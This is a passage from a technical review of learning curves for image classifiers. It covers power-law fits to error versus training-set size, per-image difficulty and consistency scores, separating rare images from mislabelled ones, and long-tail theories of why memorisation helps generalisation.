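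Beck and colleagues suggest three reasons for their steep curve: the plants in each class look much alike, the background is plain blue, and a robot labelled the images with almost no mistakes. They tested only the last, by switching 5% of the training labels to random wrong ones. The exponent went from −0.62 to about −0.38, so halving the error would take 6.3 times the data instead of 3.1. But they fitted power laws without a constant term, so if the wrong labels raised the floor that the error approaches, the fitted exponent would also move closer to zero. Their figures may also be a little too good, because the robot photographs the same plants repeatedly and the test images were drawn at random from its collection. Some test plants probably appear in the training set.

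Meir and colleagues found that training length changes the exponent. With a single pass over the data and no specially added input features, the exponent was −0.30 for networks with one hidden layer, −0.34 for two and −0.385 for three. With many passes, it was about −0.4 regardless of depth.

### Curves that a power law does not fit

A power law is not always the best description. Berman, Heckman and Klinger (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning*, trained small networks on growing subsets and fitted formulas to the test loss, not the error. On MNIST, the loss of a small convolutional network fell roughly as 1/n, with an average exponent of −1.01 over ten trials. On CIFAR-10 an exponential curve fitted better than a power law, with an R² of 0.96 against 0.92 in the trial they show:

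loss = 4.1 × e^(−0.000113n) + 0.60

If loss falls exponentially, adding a fixed number of images always removes the same fraction of the remaining loss. Here about 6,100 more images halve the loss above 0.60, whether the network already has 5,000 or 20,000. If loss follows a power law, the training set must instead grow by a fixed factor to remove the same fraction each time.

This result is weak evidence about error rates. A network that gave every CIFAR-10 class the same probability would have a loss of about 2.3, but the fitted curve is above 4 for small training sets, so those networks must have been confidently wrong on many images. Berman and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so the networks saw the smallest training sets hundreds of times and probably overfitted badly. Much of the fall in the curve could come from this overconfidence decreasing as the training set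 grows.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also found that the shape of the curve depended on the training recipe. Their CIFAR-10 error curves departed from a power law when they trained on batches of 32 images, and followed one more closely with batches of 256.

### Deriving the exponent from how training proceeds

Hestness and colleagues measured the exponents but could not explain them. D'Amico and colleagues offer an explanation based on what happens during training. They track *spectral complexity* (λ), a rough measure of how strongly the network's layers can stretch differences between inputs. Without weight decay, λ grows throughout training.

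They found two regularities. Early in training, error falls as a power of λ, along the same curve however many training images there are:

error = k₁λ^(−γ₁) + q₁

A network with few images leaves this curve early and starts to overfit, while one with more images can follow it further. The value of λ at which test error is lowest grows with the number of images n:

λ_opt = k₂n^(γ₂) + q₂

Substituting the second formula into the first gives error as a function of n and reproduces the three regions. When n is very small, q₂ dominates and error stays flat near the level of guessing. When n is very large, only the floor q₁ is left. In between, error falls as n to the power −γ₁γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two measured exponents.

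For the simple network on CIFAR-10, γ₁ is 0.21 and γ₂ is 1.32, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.28. The directly measured exponent is −0.25. On MNIST the predicted exponent is −0.60 and the measured one is −0.55, and on CIFAR-100 both are −0.16. For a single-layer network, D'Amico and colleagues derive γ₁ = 1/2 and γ₂ = 1, which gives the classical exponent of −0.5.

The first formula holds only early in training, before the point of lowest error. D'Amico and colleagues justify substituting λ_opt into it by showing that, for large training sets, all the curves of error against λ have the same shape once each is rescaled by its own best point. The whole curve therefore shifts with n in the same way as its early part.

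The agreement is good but incomplete. In one test with weak weight decay, the product for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.27 and the measured size of the exponent was 0.53, a gap of almost three times the stated uncertainty. Four other ways of measuring a network's complexity gave the same two regularities but the wrong product. Most importantly, γ₁ and γ₂ come from training runs on the same dataset, so nobody can yet calculate the exponent from the images alone. Another line of theory, covered in a later section, derives the power law from the mixture of common and rare cases in the data.

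### Forecasting large training sets from small ones

A fitted curve can be used to estimate how much test error would fall with more labelled images. For the ResNet-18 that Hoiem and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the table below extends three formulas beyond the 400 images per class they had. The first is a plain power law drawn through the fitted errors at 100 and 400 images per class. The other two are their own fits, one with a free exponent γ and one with γ fixed at −0.5.

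| Images per class | Plain power law | Extended, γ = −0.41 | Extended, γ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.9% | 44.9% | 44.8% |
| 200 | 35.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| 400 | 27.9% | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| 1,600 | 17.3% | 18.3% | 19.6% |
| 40,000 | 5.7% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

No realistic experiment could tell these curves apart between 100 and 400 images, but they differ by 2.3 points with four times the data, and with a hundred times the data the highest forecast is more than double the lowest. Hoiem and colleagues treat a fourfold extension, from 400 to 1,600 images per class, as the furthest that error can be forecast accurately. On Places365, the extended power law predicted the measured error at 1,600 images per class better than the alternatives they tried. They suggest that training four networks, on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, may be enough for a standard evaluation.

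Meir and colleagues extrapolated much further. They fitted a formula for MNIST using at most 120 examples per digit, and it gives an error of about 0.65/√n, where n is the number of examples per digit. At the full 6,000 per digit, fifty times as many, the formula predicts an error of 0.8%. This is plausible, since Nielsen's network reached 0.9% with 5,000 per digit. MNIST is a favourable case for extrapolation, though, because its images are simple and very few of its labels are wrong. The error that more data cannot remove is therefore too small to make the curve depart much from the formula.

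To decide when to stop paying people to label images, Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020), in *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, multiplied the power law by e^(−n/k), which makes error fall faster than a power law at large n. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this formula predicted later errors better than the plain power law. But at each step they had people label the images the network was least sure about, which probably explains the faster fall. The formula therefore can't be used to predict how error falls with randomly chosen images. They also found that the fitted parameters could be unstable for roughly the first three rounds of labelling.

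Each of these forecasts is a single line, and someone buying labels also needs to know how far to trust it. Hoiem and colleagues drew 95% bounds around their curves, but those bounds reflect only measurement noise and take γ and the formula as given. The table shows that the choice of formula can matter far more than this noise.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) take that choice into account in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, some falling smoothly, some falling in several stages, and some falling, rising and falling again. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part. Given a few measured points from a real curve, it returns a forecast with a range around it. Researchers can also use it to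 choose which training set size to measure next, by picking the one where its forecast is least certain.

On 72 image-classification curves from large networks, the plain power law typically missed the true error by about 11% of its value, and the extended power law by 9%. The typical miss was 4% for a formula that also models the flat start of the curve, where the error is near that of guessing, and for a *broken* power law, which joins several power laws end to end. The new method missed by about 3%. For a true error of 20%, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the plain power law.

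Its ranges were also better on average than those from the older formulas fitted with standard Bayesian sampling, judged by how much probability they gave to the values that followed. On the CIFAR-100 curves alone, however, the formula with a flat start did slightly better.

The ranges cover only the kinds of continuation that Lee and colleagues built into the artificial curves. When they cut off a curve that was still falling steadily, they always continued it the same way, because they thought a later break in the trend could not be predicted from such data. So the method forecast a steady fall for a real curve that later rose.

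## How do the curves of typical and atypical images differ?

An average test error of 10% could mean that networks misclassify every image one time in ten, or that they always misclassify the same tenth of the images. Real image collections fall between these extremes. Networks classify the most typical images correctly after training on a few thousand examples, but they often still misclassify the least typical ones after training on nearly the whole dataset.

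### One curve per image

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, call the curve for a single image its *consistency profile*. For an image x with label y, it is

C(n) = the chance that a network trained on n random images, not including x, gives x the label y

Leaving x out serves the same purpose as using a separate test set. Averaging C(n) over all images gives the average accuracy at size n, so the ordinary learning curve is one minus the average profile.

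Measuring the profiles directly for CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion networks, assuming 1,000 networks for every possible training set size and each of the 50,000 training images. Jiang and colleagues made this feasible by measuring only nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the dataset, and using each network to score all the images it had not trained on. At each size they trained 2,000 networks on different random subsets, for a total of 18,000 networks per dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used a small Inception network, a convolutional design that applies filters of different sizes side by side. Their MNIST network had no convolutions.

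The estimates are less precise at larger training set sizes. At 10% of the data, about 1,800 of the 2,000 networks were trained without a given image, compared with about 200 at 90%. For an image that networks classify correctly half the time, the standard error is therefore about 1.2 percentage points at the smallest size and 3.5 at the largest.

Jiang and colleagues list one training length per dataset, such as 80 epochs for CIFAR-10. If they trained for the same number of epochs at every training set size, models trained on larger sets took more gradient steps, which could explain some of the rise in the profiles.

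The *consistency score* is the average of the nine values in an image's profile. It is close to 1 for an image that networks get right at every size and close to 0 for one that they always get wrong.

### What the profiles look like

Jiang and colleagues plotted the results by grouping images by score and averaging the profiles in each group. Networks usually classified the top group correctly even when trained on 10% of the data. This was also true for CIFAR-100, where 10% is only about 50 images per class. CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 overall, but networks trained on small subsets classified its top-ranked images more accurately than CIFAR-10's.

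The bottom group had low accuracy at every size, even at 90%, and its accuracy was sometimes below chance. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so a network that does worse must be misled by something in the image. Some of these images look mislabelled, some are ambiguous, and some are correctly labelled but atypical, such as a burning "forest" or a fallen "bottle". More data could lower accuracy on the ambiguous images, because the network learned the common patterns better and applied them where they did not fit. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" after learning how regular English verbs work.

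Most images are between these extremes, and their accuracy rises at some point between 10% and 90% of the data.

The gap between the top and bottom groups is partly built in, because Jiang and colleagues sorted the images by the same profiles they then plotted. But sorting does not explain why networks trained on 90% of the data still misclassified so many images in the bottom group. With at least 200 networks per image at every training-set size, there are too many of these errors to be noise.

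No single training set size separates the images perfectly. With too little data, networks get most images wrong, and with plenty of data they get most of them right, so the scores bunch together at one end. Jiang and colleagues looked for the size that ranked images most like the full consistency score did. It was 10% of the data for MNIST (6,000 images), 30% for CIFAR-10 (15,000) and 40% to 50% for CIFAR-100 (20,000 to 25,000). Harder datasets need more training images before differences between test images show clearly. Since 10% was the smallest size they tried, the best size for MNIST may be smaller.

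On ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues had enough compute for only one training-set size, and trained 2,000 ResNet-50s on random 70% subsets. Most classes had a large cluster of similar photographs, typically centred close-ups, and a tail of rare or ambiguous ones. The size of the tail varied a lot between classes. Photographs of the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, were nearly all alike, while "projectile" was among the most varied classes.

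The ranking depends little on which convolutional network produces it. On CIFAR-10, scores from the Inception network had rank correlations above 0.91 (1 means an identical order) with scores from ResNet-18 and two other common designs.

### Typicality depends on the other training images

An image is easy to learn in normal training because the training set contains many others like it, not because it is easy in itself. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) tested how hard images are on their own by training AlexNet on one ImageNet image at a time. It used images that networks learn either very early or very late in normal training. The late images took an average of 40.76 gradient steps each to learn, and the early ones took 43.12.

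Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they cut each group of CIFAR-10 images to about 400. The network learned the lowest-scoring images faster, since they had fewer typical images competing with them. It got over 30% of them right by about epoch 50, compared with less than 20% in normal training. It learned the highest-scoring images more slowly, because they had lost most of the images that supported them. The gap between the two groups was still clear, probably because typical images look alike while atypical ones are odd in many different ways.

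### Accuracy profiles and the four kinds of image

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, drew a related curve for each image, the *accuracy profile*. The vertical axis is again the chance that a network classifies the image correctly. The horizontal axis is the average accuracy p of those networks on the whole test set, instead of the number of training images. They sorted images into four kinds:

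| Kind | Accuracy profile | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | close to 1 everywhere | even poor networks get it right |
| Hard | close to 0 everywhere | even the best networks get it wrong |
| Compatible | close to p | networks that get 70% of the test set right get this image right about 70% of the time |
| Non-monotone | falls in places | some better networks do worse on it |

To sort an image, they first add up the falls in its profile. If the chance of a correct answer rises to 60%, drops to 45% and then rises to 90%, the total is 0.15. An image with a total above 0.1 counts as non-monotone. They assign any other image to whichever of the three remaining shapes is closest to its profile.

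One of Kaplun and colleagues' non-monotone images is an ImageNet photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also shows a football. Weaker networks classify it as a Dalmatian, while stronger ones classify it as a football. Ambiguous or wrong labels explain many, but not all, of these drops in accuracy. They also assembled 1,000 images that appear to be correctly labelled, on which accuracy fell as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose.

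They describe the share of images in standard datasets with non-monotone profiles as significant, and it was similar across architectures. The ImageNet count is probably a little too high because they trained only ten networks per architecture. A single network changing its answer moves the measured chance of a correct answer by ten points, which is right at the threshold for counting a profile as non-monotone. For CIFAR-10 they used 50 runs and smoothed the profiles, so noise is less of a problem.

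One difficulty number per image is not enough to explain these results. In one simple theory, each image has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. Kaplun and colleagues point out that under this theory, a more skilled network can never do worse on any image. But on the non-monotone images, more skilled networks sometimes do worse.

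**Kaplun and colleagues varied training time and kept the number of training images fixed.** They trained each CIFAR-10 network from scratch on 10,000 random images and tested it twice per epoch for 30 epochs. An accuracy profile is therefore a training curve with a different horizontal axis. They chose training time because one run gives the whole range of accuracies, which takes much less computation. They also cite several studies in which training time, amount of data and model size had similar effects.

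Training time may work as a substitute for the amount of data when predicting average accuracy, but there is a clear reason to doubt this for atypical images. A random subset of 10,000 images may contain no cockpit views of airplanes, and training for more epochs won't add any. A model could keep misclassifying such a test image however long it trains, but classify it correctly when trained on more data. The share of images of each kind measured over training time therefore can't be carried over to learning curves. The finding that accuracy falls on some images is better supported, because Jiang and colleagues saw it when they varied the amount of data.

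### Cheaper difficulty scores

Few researchers can train 18,000 networks to find out which images are atypical. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from 64 networks per size, 576 in total, matched the full scores well, but training that many still takes a lot of computation on a larger dataset. Several groups have looked for scores that need only one or a few networks.

The simplest measure is *learning speed*, meaning how early in training the network starts to classify a training image correctly. Jiang and colleagues measured it by averaging the network's confidence in the correct label over all epochs so far. On CIFAR-10, this average had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. This is useful because learning speed is measured on images in the training set, while the consistency score is measured on images left out of it.

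Some measures of learning speed are unreliable, however. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, decided against scoring images by the order in which networks learn them, because the order changed with the architecture. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that the epoch at which a network finally learns an image had a correlation of only 0.52 between runs with different seeds. Averaging over epochs, as Jiang and colleagues did, probably makes learning speed reliable enough to use.

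Distances between raw pixels are almost useless for identifying atypical images, even though an atypical image is by definition far from most others with its label. Their rank correlation with the consistency score is at most about 0.15. Distances between the network's internal representations work better, though the ranking depends heavily on how one measures distance.

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) proposed *prediction depth*, which is measured across the layers of one trained network. After each layer, the method finds the 30 training images whose internal representations are closest to the test image's and predicts the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all these predictions match the network's final answer. The predictions settle in the first few layers for a typical image,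 but may not settle until the end for an atypical one.

Prediction depth measures agreement between networks more than correctness. When Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random 90% subsets of CIFAR-10, the networks agreed about images with a low depth, including some that they all got wrong. Networks are still more likely to classify images with a low depth correctly.

Carlini and colleagues compared five measures of how well a dataset represents an image:

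- how much someone must alter the image to change the network's answer
- how much the answer changes when the network continues training on other data
- how far an ensemble of different networks agrees
- how confident those networks are
- whether networks still get the image right under *differentially private* training, which adds noise so that no small group of images can have much influence

The five measures of typicality correlated strongly, even though they work in different ways. They also matched human judgment in a study with 400 people and over 100,000 images. People found atypical images much easier to spot than typical ones. Shown the same nine images, they agreed on the least representative one 80% of the time and on the most representative one 27% of the time. Random choice would give 11%.

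A more recent measure needs only one trained network. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds random noise to the network's internal activations and runs the same image through it many times. An image's *escape noise* is the lowest noise level at which the network gives its original answer no more than half the time. It correlated strongly with the consistency score on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It also correlated with the memorisation score, which measures how much including an image in the training set helps the network classify that image correctly.

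| Score | What it takes to compute | Match with the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 576 to 18,000 networks | – |
| Learning speed, averaged over epochs | one training run | rank correlation about 0.9 (CIFAR-10) |
| Distance between pixels | no network | at most about 0.15 |
| Prediction depth | one trained network | low depth means that networks agree |
| Escape noise | one trained network, many noisy passes | strong correlation (CIFAR-100, ImageNet) |

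### Telling rare images from mislabelled ones

A weakness of all these scores is that both rare and mislabelled images can come out as "difficult", even though their learning curves should be very different. More data can teach a network to recognize a rare kind of airplane, but as the network improves, it will become less likely to predict "airplane" for a bird with that label.

Jiang and colleagues found both mislabelled and rare images at the bottom of their ranking. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, removing the lowest-scoring training images at first improved accuracy, because most of them were mislabelled. After about 10,000 removals, accuracy got worse because they were removing rare images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing random ones.

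Learning speed identifies random label errors very well. When Jiang and colleagues gave 25% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels, the slowest-learned quarter contained over 95% of those images. Real mistakes are harder to find because, as Seedat and colleagues point out, people mislabel a car as a truck more often than as a dog. A network can learn an atypical car that looks a bit like a truck about as slowly as a truck labelled "car".

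Maini and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring when a network forgets each image. They split the training set into halves, A and B, and trained a network on A until it got every image right. They then continued training it on B only and recorded when it began to get each image in A wrong for good. They call this *second-split forgetting time*.

This works because training on half B corrects wrong labels but has little effect on rare images. If A contains a bird labelled "airplane", B has many similar birds with the correct label, and training on them quickly changes the network's answer back to "bird". If A contains a rare but correctly labelled airplane, B has few images like it, so the network has little reason to change its answer. In tests with artificial data, networks forgot mislabelled images quickly and rare ones slowly, and did not forget images from groups that were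 merely complicated.

To test this on real photographs, Maini and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the images. For each of four scores, the table shows the chance that a mislabelled image ranks as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Epoch learned | Average accuracy during training on A | Forgetting time on B | Learning and forgetting combined |
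|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time is far better than the epoch at which the network learned an image. It is not always better than average accuracy during training, which takes half as much computation, and it is worse on CIFAR-100. The combination is the best or joint best on all three datasets.

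Maini and colleagues grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, each made of five subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Networks learned the smaller subclasses later, but forgetting time barely depended on subclass size. So among the images a network learns late, those it forgets late are probably rare and those it forgets early are probably mislabelled.

Some atypical images behave like mislabelled ones. When Maini and colleagues trained a network only to tell CIFAR-10's horses from its airplanes, horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds were among the first images it forgot, even though their labels were correct. The network had been using the background as a clue, and the images in B reinforced this. Forgetting time therefore seems to separate images that look like another class from images that look like nothing else in the dataset, and atypical images can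 be either.

Baldock and colleagues found the same overlap with prediction depth. They measured each image's depth twice, once with networks that had trained on it and once with networks that had not. The extreme combinations, with their examples from CIFAR-10's bird class, were:

| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Description | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | easy | small garden birds |
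| low | high | looks like a different class | birds in flight against a blue sky, which look like airplanes |
| high | low | ambiguous unless the label is given | ostriches |
| high | high | ambiguous | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images are in the second row with the flying birds, and rare kinds of bird are in the last row with bad photographs. The ostriches are the most promising case, because the networks could easily connect them to other birds once they had the label. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to this type, the full network was right 25% of the time and the vote after an early layer 98%. Picking out those 100 images required knowing their labels, so this method can't improve a classifier on new images.

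Other work has combined several scores. Carlini and colleagues compared their measures and found that images that did well on the others but badly under differentially private training often formed small, coherent groups, which they call *uncommon submodes*. In MNIST, this comparison picked out every "1" with serifs in the training set. Images that the networks classified confidently, but only by memorising them, included "shirts" that looked like dresses. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) created hard images and wrong labels on purpose, so that the right answer was known for each image. Combining an image's accuracy during training with its distance from the centre of its class worked best for removing wrong labels while keeping the hard images.

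*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a network's uncertainty stays high for mislabelled images but also for some hard, correctly labelled ones, so uncertainty alone is not enough to tell them apart either. Checking throughout training whether the network's answer matches the label helps. For hard, correctly labelled images, the answer mostly switches between right and wrong, while for mislabelled images it mostly disagrees with the label from start to finish.

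These methods can narrow down the candidates, but none reliably distinguishes atypical images from mislabeled ones. For a test set of a few hundred atypical images, having several people check every label is practical and much safer.

### Do typical and atypical images have different exponents?

Consistency profiles show that networks learn typical images much earlier than atypical ones, but they don't show whether the error on the two groups falls at different rates. Measuring those rates would require fitting a separate power law to each group, which no published study seems to have done for small image classifiers.

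The closest study is probably Pukowski and Lu (2024), *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*. They used MNIST and two similar datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. They tracked how a network's internal representations of each class first draw together during training and later spread out again, and counted an image as hard if the network misclassified it at the turning point. MNIST had one hard image for every 13 easy ones.

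They then varied the number of easy and hard training images separately, and measured accuracy on easy and hard test images:

| Change to the MNIST training set | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 3,000 easy images to the hard ones | easy images | 50–61% | 90–93% |
| add all 5,000 hard images to the easy ones | hard images | 14–19% | 18–28% |

The ranges cover different splits between training and test data. The paper's introduction reports a smaller gain for easy images, from 47% to 80% with 3,250 of them, but the contrast with hard images is just as clear. Adding easy images also lowered accuracy on hard ones.

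This is good evidence that some images need far more data than others, but the numbers also depend a lot on the network, which had two hidden layers of only 20 units each and no convolutions. Nielsen's small convolutional network, described earlier, had an error of 0.9% on MNIST. If one in 14 test images is hard, that network would get about 87% of the hard images right even if all its mistakes were on them. Picking hard images by a network's own mistakes also makes the comparison partly circular.

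When Pukowski and Lu picked hard images by the network's confidence instead, only about half of the images were the same as before, and the gap between easy and hard images shrank. Any exponent for "atypical images" would therefore depend on how researchers chose them.

Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, avoided this circularity, but they studied text instead of images. About 1,000 people answered each test question, and their answers determined its difficulty. Lalor and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on 100 to 500,000 examples and modelled the odds of a correct answer from the training set size and the question's difficulty. The odds improved faster for easy questions. On one task, judging whether a film review is positive, two of the three networks got worse at the hardest reviews as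 the training set grew. Those reviews may have been the ones where people disagree about the right answer.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) gives a related theoretical result for a simple linear model in which some inputs are harder than others. The result is about a different exponent, which describes how failures decrease over repeated attempts at the same input. This exponent grows with the size of the training set, up to a limit.

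Even a careful study could be misleading if its training sets were too small. Hestness and colleagues found that error stays near the level of guessing before it starts to follow a power law, and this flat stretch could be much longer for atypical images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that error on atypical images is 95% with 1,000 training images, 90% with 10,000 and 45% with 100,000, while error on typical images halves with every tenfold increase. If a study stopped at 10,000 training images, the exponent would be about −0.02 for atypical images and −0.30 for typical ones. Between 10,000 and 100,000, it would be −0.30 for both.

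## Why would rare cases need so much more data?

Error on a rare kind of image can stay high for a long stretch of the learning curve simply because the training set has no example of it. If a kind makes up a share p of all images, the chance that n random training images include none of it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A kind of image that makes up one in 1,000 is missing from 90% of training sets of 100 images and from 37% of sets of 1,000. A training set needs about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one example, and about 15,700 for a 95% chance of at least ten. For a kind ten times rarer, the sets have to be ten times larger for the same chances.

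Suppose a network always gets a kind of image wrong until the training set has an example of it, and always gets it right afterwards. Its average error on that kind is then e^(−pn), which is not a power law. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve at n images is −pn, where pn is the expected number of examples. The slope is −0.01 at 0.01 expected examples, −1 at 1 and −3 at 3, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then drops steeply. Such a flat stretch could distort a fitted exponent, as in the invented example at the end of the previous section.

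### How missing kinds add up to a power law

A test set contains many kinds of image with different frequencies. If kind k has frequency p_k, the chance that a new image belongs to a kind missing from the training set is

E(n) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies this formula as the learning curve of a learner that is only a lookup table. The learner stores the label of every kind in its training set, recalls the label when that kind appears again, and counts as wrong on everything else.

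The shape of the curve depends on the frequencies. With 1,000 equally common kinds, the missing share falls exponentially, from 37% at 1,000 training images to 0.005% at 10,000. Real collections probably have a few common kinds and very many rare ones. A standard way to describe this is to rank the kinds from the most common (k = 1) downwards and let the frequency fall as a power of the rank:

p_k = ζk^−(1+β)

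The constant ζ (zeta) makes the frequencies add up to 1, and a smaller β (beta) means a heavier tail. With n training images, kinds much more common than 1/n are almost certainly present and kinds much rarer than 1/n are almost certainly missing. The boundary is at the rank K where ζK^−(1+β) = 1/n, so

K = (ζn)^(1/(1+β))

The kinds beyond rank K together make up about ζK^−β/β of all images. Substituting K gives a missing share proportional to

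n^−(β/(1+β))

This is a power law. If β = 1, so that the second kind is a quarter as common as the first, the exponent is −0.5. If β = 0.5, it is −0.33. The exponent of −0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured on ImageNet would require β to be about 0.45.

Novikov proves the result including its leading constant, so for β = 1 the missing share is about 0.69/√n. The table uses β = 1 and splits the kinds at a frequency of one in 1,000. Only 24 kinds are above that cutoff, but they cover 97.5% of all images.

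| Training images | Error on the 24 common kinds | Error on all rarer kinds | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6% | 97% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.35% | 74% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 28% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | about 0% | 8.8% | 0.22% |

Between 100 and 1,000 images, the exponent for the rare kinds is only about −0.11, while the error on common kinds falls exponentially. From 10,000 images on, practically every remaining mistake is on a rare kind, so the overall error and the error on rare kinds fall with the same exponent of −0.5. In this model, the power law comes entirely from the rare kinds, so typical and atypical images don't follow power laws with different exponents.

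Hutter checked the formula on artificial data, and the fitted exponents were close to the predicted ones except at very small n. On word counts from a book, in which more than half of the different words appear only once, the curve was roughly a power law and then fell faster, because a finite text has a rarest word. When Hutter added wrong labels to the model, they added an error floor and a term that shrinks as 1/√n or 1/n, depending on the error measure, but didn't change the power law from the tail. This partly justifies fitting the extended power law, with its constant, to real classifiers.

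### What the lookup table leaves out

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, mainly because a lookup table cannot generalise, so it learns nothing about seaplanes from other airplanes. Hutter suggests the analysis would nearly carry over if someone could divide images in advance into cells of similar pictures, with each cell acting as one kind. More plausibly, the cells depend on the data. A network trained on more images has better internal features, so it may treat images as one kind that a weaker network would separate into ten.

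The lookup table also needs only one example to learn each kind. In Novikov's version, the learner learns a kind from each example only with probability w. Without forgetting, this has the same effect as shrinking the training set from n images to wn. At w = 0.1, the learner needs ten times as many images to reach the same error, but the exponent is unchanged. If the learner can also forget, the error levels off above zero.

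Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mostly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner. The measurements on small networks only partly support this. Exponents vary a lot between datasets, but they also differ between a simple convolutional network and a ResNet on the same CIFAR-10 images, and the lookup-table model cannot produce that difference.

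A straight line on logarithmic axes is also weak evidence for a long tail. Novikov shows that averaging many exponential curves with different speeds gives the same shape. The speeds could differ between learners or between the patterns that a network fits during training. Telling these causes apart requires looking at individual images.

### Why memorising a single image can pay

Networks behave a little like lookup tables. They typically get 95% to 100% of their training images right, even on datasets where they get only 50% to 80% of test images right, so they must have memorised many of the labels, including wrong ones. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proposed an explanation of why memorisation helps, which became the *long-tail theory*.

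In this theory, each class is a mixture of *subpopulations*, such as a certain species of bird in flight or a certain species half hidden by leaves. Subpopulations need not have names. All images in a subpopulation share a label, and the learner often can't predict that label until the training set contains an example from that subpopulation. As evidence that real classes have this structure, Feldman cites a 2014 analysis of SUN, a collection of scene photographs. The analysis found long tails both in the number of examples per object and in which parts of a bus or a person were visible.

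The images of interest are *singletons*, each the only training image from its subpopulation. In a numerical version of Feldman's example, half of all images come from 500 subpopulations that each make up one image in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each make up one in a million. A random training set of 1,000 images will contain about 184 singletons from the first group and 500 from the second. Memorising a singleton from the first group gives the right answer on 0.1% of all future images. Memorising one from the second group gives it on only 0.0001%, which is negligible.

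The learner has only one example of each of these kinds and doesn't know how common each kind is, so it can't tell the 184 useful images from the 500 worthless ones. It has to memorise all 684 to benefit from the 184. If it ignored them all, it would have to guess on the 184 useful kinds, which make up 18.4% of future images.

Feldman's main theorem states this cost in general:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

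Here τ (tau) is the average frequency of kinds that appeared exactly once in training. For a tail of 50,000 kinds, where the kth most common has frequency proportional to 1/k, and n = 50,000 training images, τ is about 0.47/n. Singletons, the images whose kind appeared only once, make up about 17% of the training set. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on every singleton gets nine in ten of them wrong. This adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a best achievable error of about 15%.

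Ignoring singletons raises test error noticeably only if many kinds have a frequency close to 1/n. If all the singletons came from far rarer kinds, ignoring them would add almost no error. A power-law tail has kinds near 1/n at every n, so as the training set grows, memorising reduces error on rarer and rarer kinds.

The same argument applies when labels may be wrong. A learner can't check a singleton's label against similar training images, so its best strategy is to memorise the label if it is more likely to be right than any other. The benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain. In a common subpopulation, memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm, because similar images have the correct label. Methods for finding label errors have trouble telling them from rare images, as the previous section described, possibly because the labels of rare images are hard to check.

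### Testing the theory one image at a time

The theory makes a prediction about real networks, which is that many test images should depend on one particular training image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this with two scores. The memorisation score of a training image i is

mem(i) = (chance of labelling i correctly after training with i) − (chance of labelling i correctly after training without i)

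A score near 1 means that the network classifies the image correctly only if it was trained on that image. The *influence* of training image i on test image j is the same difference in accuracy with and without i in the training set, but measured on j instead of i.

Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained networks on random subsets, as Jiang and colleagues did for the consistency profiles. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, each on 70% of the data, so about 1,400 networks trained with a given ImageNet image and about 600 without it. *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), recommends retraining methods like this one when there is enough computing power. The main alternative, called influence functions, avoids retraining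 by using the curvature of the training loss to estimate the effect of removing an image. Its assumptions fail for deep networks, and its estimates poorly match the effect of actually removing the image.

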